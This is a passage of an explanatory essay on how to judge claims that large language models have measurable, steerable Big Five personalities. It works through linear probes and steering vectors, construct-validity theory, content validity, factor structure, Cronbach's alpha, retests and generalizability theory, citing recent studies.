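# How to judge claims that language models have steerable personalities

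## What is being claimed, and what validity means

Large language models are programs that generate text, and users often talk about them as if they had personalities, describing one as warm and another as blunt or too eager to please. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to measure these differences. They give models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, search the models' internal activity for patterns that go with a trait, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. Developers care about the results because users care about a model's personality. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) note that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested at what they saw as a duller personality, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

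Frising and Balcells showed Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internals are open to inspection, ten statements and asked it to select the five that best fitted its persona. Five of the statements suit an extravert ("I make friends easily") and five an introvert ("I keep in the background"). They then repeated the task while adding a vector labelled "extraversion" to the model's internal state at a range of strengths. The model picked more extravert statements as the strength increased, and with the best of the vectors the number never fell. This shows that a vector named after a trait can raise the score for that trait. It doesn't show whether Llama has any extraversion for the vector to raise, and much of the published work fails to separate the two claims.

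### The parts of the experiment

A language model is a system that developers train to predict the next word in a sequence. "Large" refers to the number of adjustable parameters, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) puts in the billions and possibly now the trillions. After this training alone, a model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a raw Llama model that had to complete a sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. According to Lambert, one stage of this training is largely about style, and much of what users call personality presumably comes from that stage.

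The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing. The system prompt is the part a developer writes to set a role or manner for the whole conversation, and users usually can't see it. To produce the next word, the model passes each fragment of text through a stack of layers, and every layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in that space.

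A questionnaire item is a statement that respondents rate, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Memory Inception* (2026), a paper on steering methods, gives its models the item "Am the life of the party". Agreement with this item counts towards extraversion, while agreement with "I don't talk a lot" counts against it, so the scorer subtracts the second rating from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. Extraversion is one of the Big Five, a set of continuous dimensions of human personality that also includes openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (which some researchers score in reverse, as emotional stability). Psychologists arrived at the five through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers.

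A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build theirs, Frising and Balcells first had Llama fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, Tony Soprano among them, and explain every answer briefly. The ratings gave each character five trait scores and the explanations gave a self-description. They put the self-descriptions into the system prompt, asked the model ten questions, some of which invite personality ("Describe a situation where you had to make a difficult decision") and some of which hardly do (the primary colours), and recorded the activations. For each trait and layer they then fitted a straight line:

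$$s_i = w^{\top} a_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ is the average activation over all characters with that score, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The vector $w$ is the trait's direction. An activation further along it gets a higher predicted score.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model generates text, in order to change its behaviour. With $h$ for the activation, $r$ for the direction and $\alpha$ for the strength, the operation is

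$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite pole. Frising and Balcells reused their probe directions as steering vectors. (Another recipe, the persona vector, starts from contrasting prompts.) Beyond a strength of about 0.4 in either direction, Llama produced gibberish.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) varied a single internal feature associated with extraversion from −1 to +1 and recorded how a model described its own likely behaviour. The sample answer was "full of energy and enthusiasm" at +1 and "kind and respectful, while still enjoying the situation" at −1. The paper counts this as strong causal steering that matches the construct. The +1 answer does sound extraverted, but the −1 answer sounds less like introversion than good manners. In Big Five terms that would be closer to agreeableness, and a reader who saw only the +1 answer would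 miss the mismatch.

### Five claims that look like one

Results of this kind can support any of five claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What the Llama experiment offers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | An intervention can move a questionnaire score | Direct support, most clearly in a forced choice between statements |
| Decoding | A probe can read the trait from activations | Support: the directions also separate adjectives with known positive and negative links to each trait |
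| Control | An intervention can change behaviour selectively | Weak support: little influence on open-ended writing, and further context in the prompt easily overrides the vector |
| Disposition | The unmodified model has a stable tendency | Nothing |
| Equivalence | That tendency is the same trait as in humans | Nothing |

The last column is not a criticism of the experiment. In their introduction, Frising and Balcells leave open whether assistants have personalities in the strict human sense, and use the word as shorthand for differences that users perceive between models. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that language models exhibit "distinct and consistent personalities". This is a disposition claim, and the steering result is not evidence for or against it.

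Being able to move a model's score does not show that the model has a disposition, because the score may have had no settled value before. Suppose an unsteered model picked its five statements at random. Over many runs it would average 2.5 extravert picks and have no tendency either way, yet a strong enough steering vector could still push it to five out of five. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a simulation study that gave its artificial participants Big Five profiles and checked them by questionnaire, raises a related worry. It notes that scores shift with paraphrase, item order and conversation history, so a profile that passes the check may not last through a longer interaction, and it does not claim that its own check rules this out.

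Decoding also falls short because the Llama probe was built from activations recorded while the model was playing 406 other characters, so it detects the extraversion of whoever the prompt describes. A reader can similarly tell that a character in a novel is shy without being shy themselves. Decoding a trait also doesn't guarantee control over it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarizes the Llama result as effective probes but weaker steering vectors. This is unsurprising, because a quantity inside the network can correlate with a trait while having little effect on the output.

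Control is the easiest of the three claims to read too much into. A vector that makes Llama livelier shows that the model can produce lively text, but it is almost no evidence of how lively the model is without the vector, just as a person's talkativeness after a few drinks is little guide to how talkative they are sober. The intervention may also change less than the trait's name implies. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that extraversion was the easiest trait for one of its methods to move, and suggests this is because the trait has fairly stable markers in wording, such as social verbs and energetic adverbs, which every method it tried can adjust. Adding energetic adverbs changes the model's style, but the control claim also requires a change in what the model does, and it requires other traits to stay roughly where they were. *Memory Inception* checks this last condition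 by reporting the average absolute change in the other four traits alongside the change in the target trait.

A tendency that recurs when no steering vector is added would support the claim that a model has a disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states that a profile that comes from a trait recurs across items, framings and tasks, whereas one that does not can change with how the questions are asked. If a steering vector fails, the model may still have a disposition, because a stable tendency could be spread over its activations in a way that no single straight direction captures.

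Equivalence is a still stronger claim. A model that greeted every user effusively, whatever the prompt, would have a genuine disposition. But extraversion in people is a set of tendencies that go together, such as talkativeness, seeking company and being at ease in it. If the model's effusive greetings didn't go along with any other such tendencies, "extraversion" would be the wrong name for its disposition.

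### What makes a score valid

In many areas of AI evaluation, scores don't always measure what they are supposed to. Kearns describes how researchers have used statistical methods to extract general "capabilities" from models' benchmark results, and how these capabilities are often proxies for model size. Psychologists have debated this problem since the 1950s under the name "construct validity", which is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after.

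The term "construct validity" became established through Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). We can check a test meant to predict success in a job by waiting to see who succeeds, but we can't observe anxiety directly, because it is a construct, which they define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a web of laws, which they called a nomological network. Some of these laws link the construct to other constructs, and some link it to things that people can observe. Interpreting a test as a measure of a construct is justified when its scores behave as the network predicts.

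They illustrate the procedure with an invented test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation alone doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. So they add further results. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores decrease, as expected, from patients in anxiety states to depressed patients, normal subjects and psychopathic personalities. X also has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. These negligible correlations rule out ambition fairly well, and they are as important to the argument as the positive ones.

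Cronbach and Meehl thought of validity as a matter of degree, on which one could sometimes put numerical bounds. Take a test of creativity, where creativity by definition excludes knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16 per cent, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then .60², or 36 per cent, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share would therefore be between 36 and 84 per cent. Few studies of language models offer even an interval this wide. Human psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantified validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended in 1955, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

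Two of their remarks apply almost directly to the Llama case. The first is that if a passing influence swings scores over a wide range, this limits how far a score can reflect a person's typical behaviour. Their examples include tests whose results change when people are told to impress an employer instead of telling the truth. A steering vector is a passing influence of this kind. But they also allowed that an experimenter could deliberately induce a state to check that the test detects it. Which reading applies depends on what else changes. Their second remark, a distinction they borrow, is that a test's sensitivity to coaching counts in its favour if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, and against it if only the score improves. By that standard, the vector's weak influence on Llama's open-ended writing is a bad sign, though it does not show where the fault lies. The vector may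 not carry extraversion, the ten statements may not measure it in a language model, or the test of free writing may have been too coarse to detect the effect.

Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no instrument measures both, because one theory ties the two measurement procedures to a single quantity. Justifying the use of a human word such as "extraversion" for a model would likewise require a network of laws in which the human score and the model's score play the same role. So far, the experiments have only given humans and models the same questionnaire.

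*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) broadened the account by defining validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take because of them. Validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself. This idea was already present in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, explicitly including the behaviour of groups, institutions and objects. We can therefore apply his framework to a language model without first deciding whether the model is enough like a person.

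Messick describes two ways an interpretation of scores can fail. A measure may leave out important parts of the construct, as an extraversion questionnaire would if it asked only about parties. Its scores may also contain construct-irrelevant variance, meaning consistent differences that come from something other than the construct, such as a habit of ticking one side of the page or familiarity with the test material. Messick gives the example of a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. The same problem can easily arise with language models, because they are trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the test material.

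He also sorts the evidence under six headings. Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct, and substantive evidence concerns whether respondents go through the processes the theory describes. Structural evidence concerns whether the scoring combines items in a way that matches the structure of the construct. Generalisability concerns whether the interpretation still holds when the task, setting, occasion or rater changes. External evidence comes from relations with other measures and with behaviour outside the test, and consequential evidence comes from what happens when people use the scores. No single heading is compulsory, but anyone who omits one should justify the omission.

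A third account rejects most of this apparatus. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. Correlations with other measures may be useful clues, but they do not make a test valid. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but measuring shoe size does not test reading. They conclude that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores, rather than the relations between attributes. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, explains that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of measuring instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw.

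### Two verdicts on one vector

An assessor who follows Messick would first ask which interpretation is being claimed. "Adding this vector makes Llama choose more extravert statements" barely goes beyond the data, and the evidence supports it. "Adding this vector makes Llama more extraverted" has some support, but the effect weakens in free writing and breaks down when the prompt contains other material, so the claim generalises poorly and has little external evidence behind it. "Llama's score without the vector is its level of extraversion" has no support from the experiment. Validity is a matter of degree and may differ by use. The same vector might be adequate for producing varied test dialogues but far from adequate for certifying the temperament of a companion app.

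An assessor who follows Borsboom and colleagues would at first be more impressed, because their criterion is causal and here the experimenter changes an internal quantity and sees the score respond. No one can do that to extraversion in a human being. But the intervention shows only that something along this direction affects which statements the model chooses. That something could be extraversion, a leaning towards sociable vocabulary, or compliance with the kind of character the prompt seems to call for. The criterion also concerns variation in the attribute itself, and a steering vector may push the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. To show that this direction produces Llama's everyday score, an experimenter would have to remove the model's own activity along it, see whether the score changes, and then trace the path from there to the answer. Until someone does this,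 the question remains open, and further correlations would not settle it.

The two assessors would order different experiments. The first would want more measures and more settings, as in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), which scored its injected vectors on both a 120-item questionnaire and situational judgement tests, where respondents say what they would do in a given situation. The second would want experiments that trace the mechanism. There is a strong case for doing both, because each covers a weakness of the other. Measures can agree because they share a flaw, and a well-traced mechanism can turn out to produce something other than the trait. Neither assessor would conclude that the model is extraverted just because the vector raises its score.

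### The rival explanations

Both approaches depend on ruling out other causes of the same numbers. For language models five stand out.

- Prompt wording: prompts with the same meaning, or the same answer options in another order, can produce substantially different scores, a result that both *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) and *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cite from earlier work as a reason for doubt.
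- Response bias: a model may favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.
- Knowledge of the questionnaire: the standard items are in the public domain, and according to research that *Beyond Persona Prompting* reviews, models lean towards the desirable answers once they infer that they are taking a personality test.
- Text leakage into the probe: if the prompt contains a description of the character, as it did when Frising and Balcells collected their activations, a probe may detect the words of the description and nothing deeper.
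- A judge that shares the model's biases: when a second language model grades the free text, as in *Memory Inception*, the two may have the same mistaken idea of what extraversion sounds like, and graders have slants of their own, which is why *Persona Matters* (2026) steered the graders as well as the writers.

The format of a test can remove some of these and leave others. Llama had to pick exactly five statements out of ten, so a habit of agreeing with everything could not have raised its extraversion count, but a habit of picking from the top of the list could have if the extravert statements came first.

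## Defining the trait, the items and what counts as one respondent

Many of these rival explanations are hard to rule out once the results are in, so an assessor should make two decisions before measuring anything. The first is what counts as part of the trait. Suppose a vector raises a model's extraversion score and the model also starts using more exclamation marks. An assessor who never decided whether exclamation marks belong to extraversion can call the increase a success or a side effect, whichever suits. The second decision is whose extraversion to measure, since "the model" can mean several things.

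### What the trait should change, and what it should leave alone

When psychologists validate a new scale for people, they sometimes have experts predict how strongly it will correlate with each of a list of other measures, then check those predictions against data. Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) took expert predictions and data for nine scales and subscales and had ChatGPT and Gemini make the same predictions. The chatbots' predictions agreed strongly with the experts' and were about as consistent from one trial to the next as the experts were with each other. This is a problem for people who give personality questionnaires to chatbots, because a model that can predict how human traits correlate might produce a human-looking pattern of answers from that knowledge alone.

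A specification of extraversion for a language model might require a more extraverted model to start a new topic more often when the user lets one drop. When it works as an agent that can either look something up or ask another agent, it should ask more often. Both tendencies should appear in work on a tax return as well as in small talk. Its arithmetic should not get better or worse, and it should not become more likely to accept a user's false claims. It may use more exclamation marks, but they don't count as evidence. Someone else could reasonably specify the trait differently, as long as they do so before seeing the scores.

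*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) proposes defining a trait for language models by keeping the construct's role in the nomological network and removing whatever presupposes a body, felt experience or a life history. Under this rule, extraversion still includes seeking company but not enjoying it. What remains may be a good trait, but the more an assessor removes, the weaker the case for using the human trait's name.

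### Who is answering

A person who fills in a questionnaire is one respondent. With a language model there are at least four candidates:

- the weights, which are the parameters that training has fixed;
- the weights together with a system prompt, which is what most users meet;
- a persona that a prompt induces, such as Tony Soprano;
- one conversation, in which earlier turns influence later answers.

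A model needs a prompt to produce an answer, so a claim about its weights is a claim about what stays constant over a range of prompts, and the assessor has to say which range. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 variants from two families of open models, giving all of them identical raw text without the usual chat formatting. Any difference between a model and its instruction-tuned version (the one trained further to follow instructions) then had to come from the weights. However, few users use models without chat formatting.

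Two products built on the same model can differ. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring such differences, shows several models explaining the acronym HTTP. All of them explain it correctly, but the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o uses more bold type and emojis than the version developers use through OpenAI's API. Assessors who report a score for "GPT-4o" therefore need to state which version they tested.

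The choice of respondent also determines what counts as inconsistency. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, list six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait: it is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it differs between individuals, influences their behaviour and summarises that behaviour aptly. They conclude that language models do not fully meet any of the six. On stability over time, though, they report a shortage of evidence, with some studies finding similar scores on repeated testing and another finding limited stability.

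Part of their case against consistency is that models take on whatever personality a prompt assigns. That is a fair objection if the respondent is the weights. But if the respondent is the model plus its system prompt, a new prompt creates a new respondent, and the change in scores is no more surprising than a difference between two people. Other evidence they cite is harder to explain this way. Models adapt their answers to the user as an interaction goes on, and their personality profiles become less consistent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, adds that the same model may display different traits on different conversational topics. In these cases the score can change even when the model and its system prompt stay the same.

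### Why one structure need not carry over to another

Researchers often want to know a trait's structure (which answers go together and how many separate traits they form) as well as its level. The structure they find depends on who the respondents are. In this invented example, a researcher scores extraversion and agreeableness from 1 to 5 in three groups of four respondents.

| Respondents | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Correlation |
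|---|---|---|---|
| One model playing four characters | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 0 |
| Four models without a persona | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | +1 |
| One model at four points in a conversation | 3.6, 3.4, 3.2, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | −1 |

Each row has an ordinary explanation. The four characters were written with one shy and unkind, one shy and kind, and so on, so the traits are independent. The four models went through different amounts of the same training, which made them both livelier and nicer. In the conversation, the user gradually became upset, and the model talked less and comforted more. A researcher who saw only the characters would report two separate traits. Among the four models, a single number could describe both traits, and within the conversation one trait falls as the other rises. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, yet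 any one typist makes more errors when hurrying.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that factor analysis starts from correlations in a sample of respondents and assumes that the same factor structure holds for every member of the population they were drawn from. It isn't obvious that "language models" are such a population, since the term covers many different architectures that share little beyond predicting the next token.

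Personas appeal to researchers because they can supply any number of respondents. *Tracing Psychometric Inference* used the answers of 272 real people to seven questionnaires. It put one person's answers to one questionnaire into the system prompt, had the model complete the other six as that person, and repeated this for each of the seven questionnaires. It then compared the correlations among 16 subscales in the model's answers with those in the human data. It also checked for simple copying and found that pairs of subscales from the questionnaire in the prompt did not systematically match the human correlations more closely than other pairs did. A good match in this design is evidence that a model has learned how people's answers correlate, but it doesn't show how the model's own answers correlate when it has no persona.

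Even with personas, the human factor structure may not appear. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used prompted personas as respondents and did not recover the five factors. That standard is reasonable because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, extraversion items should correlate more highly with each other than with neuroticism items. The same paper explains that studies fitting the human factor model to language models' answers have found a poor fit.

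### Whether the items can apply to a model at all

The questionnaire item "I like to go to parties" makes sense for a person, but a language model can't go to parties. If a model agrees, it may be making a false statement about itself, describing the character it is playing, or producing the most likely continuation of a questionnaire. Zierahn and colleagues give "I leave my belongings around" as another standard item that doesn't apply to models, and note that models frequently refuse to answer personality items.

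Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the construct and nothing else. Researchers usually test it by asking experts. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for users of AI, recruited seven people with at least one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or scale development, and had them judge whether the items captured the construct. A common way to summarise such ratings is the content validity index,

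$$\text{CVI} = \frac{\text{experts who rate the item relevant}}{\text{all experts}}$$

with a rule of thumb that an item needs about .78. With seven experts, six votes give .86 and five give .71, so one person's change of mind can decide whether an item passes. It therefore matters who is on the panel. In the value alignment study, four experts rated themselves as expert in scale development and four in AI alignment, but three people were in both groups, which leaves two who claimed neither. A panel for personality items would need people who know the trait and people who know what a language model can do.

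When an item fails, the assessor can try to rewrite it. "I leave my belongings around" is meant to detect disorderliness, so for a model that writes software it could become "I leave temporary files behind when I finish a task", and anyone can check the answer. The party item is harder to adapt. "I join in a group chat without waiting for someone to address me" keeps some of the sociability but loses the appetite for excitement. If every rewrite loses something like this, the questionnaire measures talkativeness under the heading of extraversion, which is Messick's first kind of failure. *A validity-guided workflow* likewise requires anyone who adapts a test to show that the construct is meaningful in the new setting, since being able to reword the items doesn't establish this. It also advises against using the standard items verbatim, because models may have been trained on them, and recommends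 combining self-descriptions with behavioural scenarios and forced choices.

People can also rate how far an item presupposes an inner life. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dominant dimension in the answers. Annotators then rated 300 items on six properties, including inner-life content, without seeing the models' responses. They agreed only moderately on which items had inner-life content (.645, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings of this content correlated .225 with the items' links to the dominant dimension, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in those links. A questionnaire score for giving socially desirable answers, a form of response bias, correlated .910 with the dimension. The first correlation is across items and the second is across models, so they aren't directly comparable,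 but they suggest that inner-life content is not the main influence on the answers.

### Five inventories and 244 models

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, July 2026) adds data to the argument the same group made in *LLMs Aren't Human*. The researchers first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories. Items in their original human wording did not reach a sufficient level of content validity, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

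Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. The five-factor structure did not appear either, because four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training had systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. They conclude that language models' Big Five scores do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality, and that using them to compare or govern models is misleading.

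The content review makes these results more informative. With the original items, a defender of model personality could have blamed the results on items that mention parties and belongings. That explanation is weaker because adapted items can pass the review. The results also show that experts can agree a set of items covers five traits and respondents' answers can still fail to separate them.

The collapse is strong evidence against using the inventory to give a model five separate scores. A correlation of .92 means that two traits share about 85 per cent of their variance, so ranking models on four of the Big Five would produce largely the same ranking each time. The collapse is weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model. If alignment training raises several desirable traits together, and some models have had more of it than others, those traits will correlate across models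 even if each model can keep them separate, as in the second row of the invented example. The sample may also hold less information than its size implies, because the 244 models come from only 49 families, about five per family, and closely related models are likely to answer alike.

### Does low variance disprove a trait?

The 3 per cent figure is the easiest to over-read. If the total variance in scores is 1, the variance between models is .03 and its square root is about .17, so a typical model sits about a sixth of a standard deviation from the average model. What this implies depends on the other 97 per cent. Some of it could be a profile that the models share, for instance if all of them score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Some of it could be noise. If all of it were independent noise, then after averaging $k$ scores per model the share of variance due to real differences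 between models would be

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97/k}$$

which is 3 per cent for a single score and about 76 per cent for the average of 100. Small differences can be real, and with enough repetition an assessor could rank models on them. It might not be worth the trouble.

Psychologists who define traits as differences between individuals would hardly call something a trait if nobody differed on it. Zierahn and colleagues include such differences among their six features, and point out that shared safety constraints and system instructions may make models behave alike. But the disposition claim is about each model by itself, so a model can have a tendency even if every other model has it too. If a hundred thermostats are set to 20 degrees, each one still keeps its room at 20 degrees. Low variance between models with similar training is therefore a strong reason not to rank them, but little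 evidence about whether each one has the tendency.

A tendency can be harder to demonstrate when a model is very steady, because the usual statistics need respondents who differ. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to 11 models and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when the items for a trait rise and fall together across respondents. With persona prompts, the average alpha for each trait was between .79 and .86, similar to human samples. When the study varied a grid of parameter settings instead, GPT-4o Mini gave almost the same answers every time, and its alpha was about zero for every trait. Someone who saw only the coefficient might wrongly conclude that the model answered erratically.

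An assessor who can't find enough variation between similar models can look for it between models that differ more, such as base and instruction-tuned models. Zierahn and colleagues found a shift between these in their July study, which shows that the inventory can detect a difference when training creates one. It would take a test of behaviour to establish whether the training changed what the models do or only how they describe themselves.

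The inventory may also measure the wrong differences. *LLMs Aren't Human* proposes some that might suit models better, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, how readily it adapts, and its stylistic tendencies. Contreras has written a questionnaire specifically for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* offers some encouragement for this approach. It describes a method that infers a model's values from its free text and that largely reproduced the circular arrangement of values in Schwartz's theory of human values.

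### When "personality" means style

A public benchmark for style, AA-PersonalityBench, appeared in October 2026. *AI Model Evaluations*, the benchmark catalogue of the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes it as a measure of how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. The benchmark combines 30 judged personality traits into 8 indexes and also measures 21 communication characteristics.

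This is useful to someone choosing a model to write to customers, and it avoids the problem of the parties because the benchmark measures what a model writes rather than what it says about itself. A style score describes a sample of text. If people or models rate a model's replies as warm, "warm" is a fair description of those replies, whether or not a trait called warmth produced them. A trait claim goes further because it predicts what the model will do in situations the sample didn't include.

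A style can still be a real disposition. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers to every kind of question, under many different system prompts, has a stable tendency to do so, and this may well be easier to establish than any Big Five trait. But it would be a mistake to infer agreeableness from style alone. To test whether a warm style goes with an agreeable disposition, an assessor could give models that score high and low on warmth a task that leaves no room for warm wording, for example dividing a sum of money with another player by typing a single number. If the warm models offer no more than the others, their warmth may be limited to how they write.

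## Checking that the score repeats when the prompt changes

Comparing warm models with cold ones only makes sense if the models that score as warm today would also do so tomorrow, or when an assessor phrases the questions differently. Psychologists call the degree to which a score would repeat its reliability. In the classical model, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

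$$X = T + E, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

Here $\sigma^2_T$ and $\sigma^2_E$ are the variances of the true scores and the errors across respondents. If $\sigma^2_T$ is .08 and $\sigma^2_E$ is .02, reliability is .80.

Despite its name, the "true score" $T$ is only the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, those two kilos are part of the true score. A reliable extraversion score can therefore measure something other than extraversion. How reliable it looks also depends on what the assessor varies between repetitions.

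### Why a high alpha is weak evidence of a trait

An assessor who has given a questionnaire only once can still compare its items with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_X}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma^2_i$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma^2_X$ is the variance of their total scores. When the items are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, and alpha is zero. The more they go together, the more the total varies and the higher alpha is.

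But alpha can be high when the items don't all measure the same trait. Suppose five items ask about talkativeness and five about tidiness. Every item has a variance of 1, items on the same subject correlate .6, and items on different subjects don't correlate at all. The item variances add up to 10 and the variance of the total is 34, so alpha is (10/9)(1 − 10/34), or .78. Many researchers would accept that figure, although the total mixes two unrelated traits. Alpha also rises with the number of items if the average correlation stays the same. With fifty items and an average correlation of only .10, alpha is about .85.

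Language models give items further reasons to go together. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the dominant dimension, which closely tracked socially desirable answering, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. Two items could correlate through that dimension and have little else in common. (A habit of answering on one side of the scale can also inflate alpha.)

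A model may also recognise that "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable" belong together and answer them alike for that reason. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested this by looking for the same pattern outside questionnaires. On established questionnaires, items for the same construct received similar scores. The pattern disappeared when the study used the probabilities that the models assigned to written responses expressing different values. It reappeared when the researchers scored the same responses by raters' judgements, so the responses themselves did not explain its absence. The study shows that the consistency was limited to the questionnaires, but it doesn't prove that recognition caused it.

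### Why a rerun is not a retest

In a retest, the same respondents answer the same questions again later, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores. If errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, this correlation equals the reliability. People who retake a test a month later are in a different mood and have forgotten many of their answers, so a high correlation shows that the scores are stable despite those changes.

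Running a prompt again changes much less. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from occasional numerical differences in the computation. The retest correlation is then 1, even for a questionnaire made up of nonsense sentences. At a higher temperature, reruns usefully show how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers, but they don't show what happens when the question changes.

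*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that scores can vary little across repeated runs and still shift when the conversation changes. Models played patients and filled in a questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. In 30 per cent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 independent runs gave exactly the same score. But when the study added a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, the scores of four out of five models rose as the dialogue went on.

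Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 inventories to 22 models, three times at each of four temperature settings. They report that scores were very stable on two personality inventories and much less stable on scales of depression and anxiety, and they relate this to the finding that people's symptoms change more than their traits. They used only one prompt, chosen because it produced the fewest refusals and the most valid answers, so they tested whether scores repeat across runs and temperatures but not whether they repeat when the prompt is reworded.

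Fedorinina and colleagues report the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which may also explain part of the contrast between traits and symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 2 is 40 per cent of a mean of 5 but only 3 per cent of a mean of 65, so scales on which models score low can look unstable. They advise caution with the largest percentages, though they don't think low mean scores explain them entirely.

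Some researchers have waited between tests, as they would with people. *Personality testing of large language models*, an earlier study in *Royal Society Open Science*, examined whether models' answers stay stable over time. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent, while the reliability of GPT-4 and Gemini varied. This method is closer to a human retest, but time alone doesn't change a model with fixed weights. If a hosted model's answers change over several weeks, the developer may have updated it, in which case the assessor has tested two different models. The nearest equivalent to retesting a person on another day is testing the model in a new conversation, with different wording and perhaps a different user.

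### Dividing the variance among its sources

Generalizability theory separates the sources of error that the classical model combines into a single term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, explains that researchers use the theory to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions generalises to others they consider equally acceptable. The models are the raters in the tutorial, but in a personality study they are what the researcher wants to measure, and the conditions are the prompt wording, item order, language and session.

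Changing a condition can shift all the models' scores together or change their ranking. Suppose model A scores 3.6 and model B scores 3.4 under one wording. A second wording that lowers both by .4 leaves A ahead, but one that lowers A to 3.2 and raises B to 3.8 reverses the ranking. In the theory, the common shift contributes to a prompt variance, $\sigma^2_p$, and the reordering to a model-by-prompt variance, $\sigma^2_{mp}$. Item order, language and session each have a similar pair of terms if the study varies them. The researcher estimates these variances by running every model under every condition.

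If wording is the only condition that varies, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_p n_i}}$$

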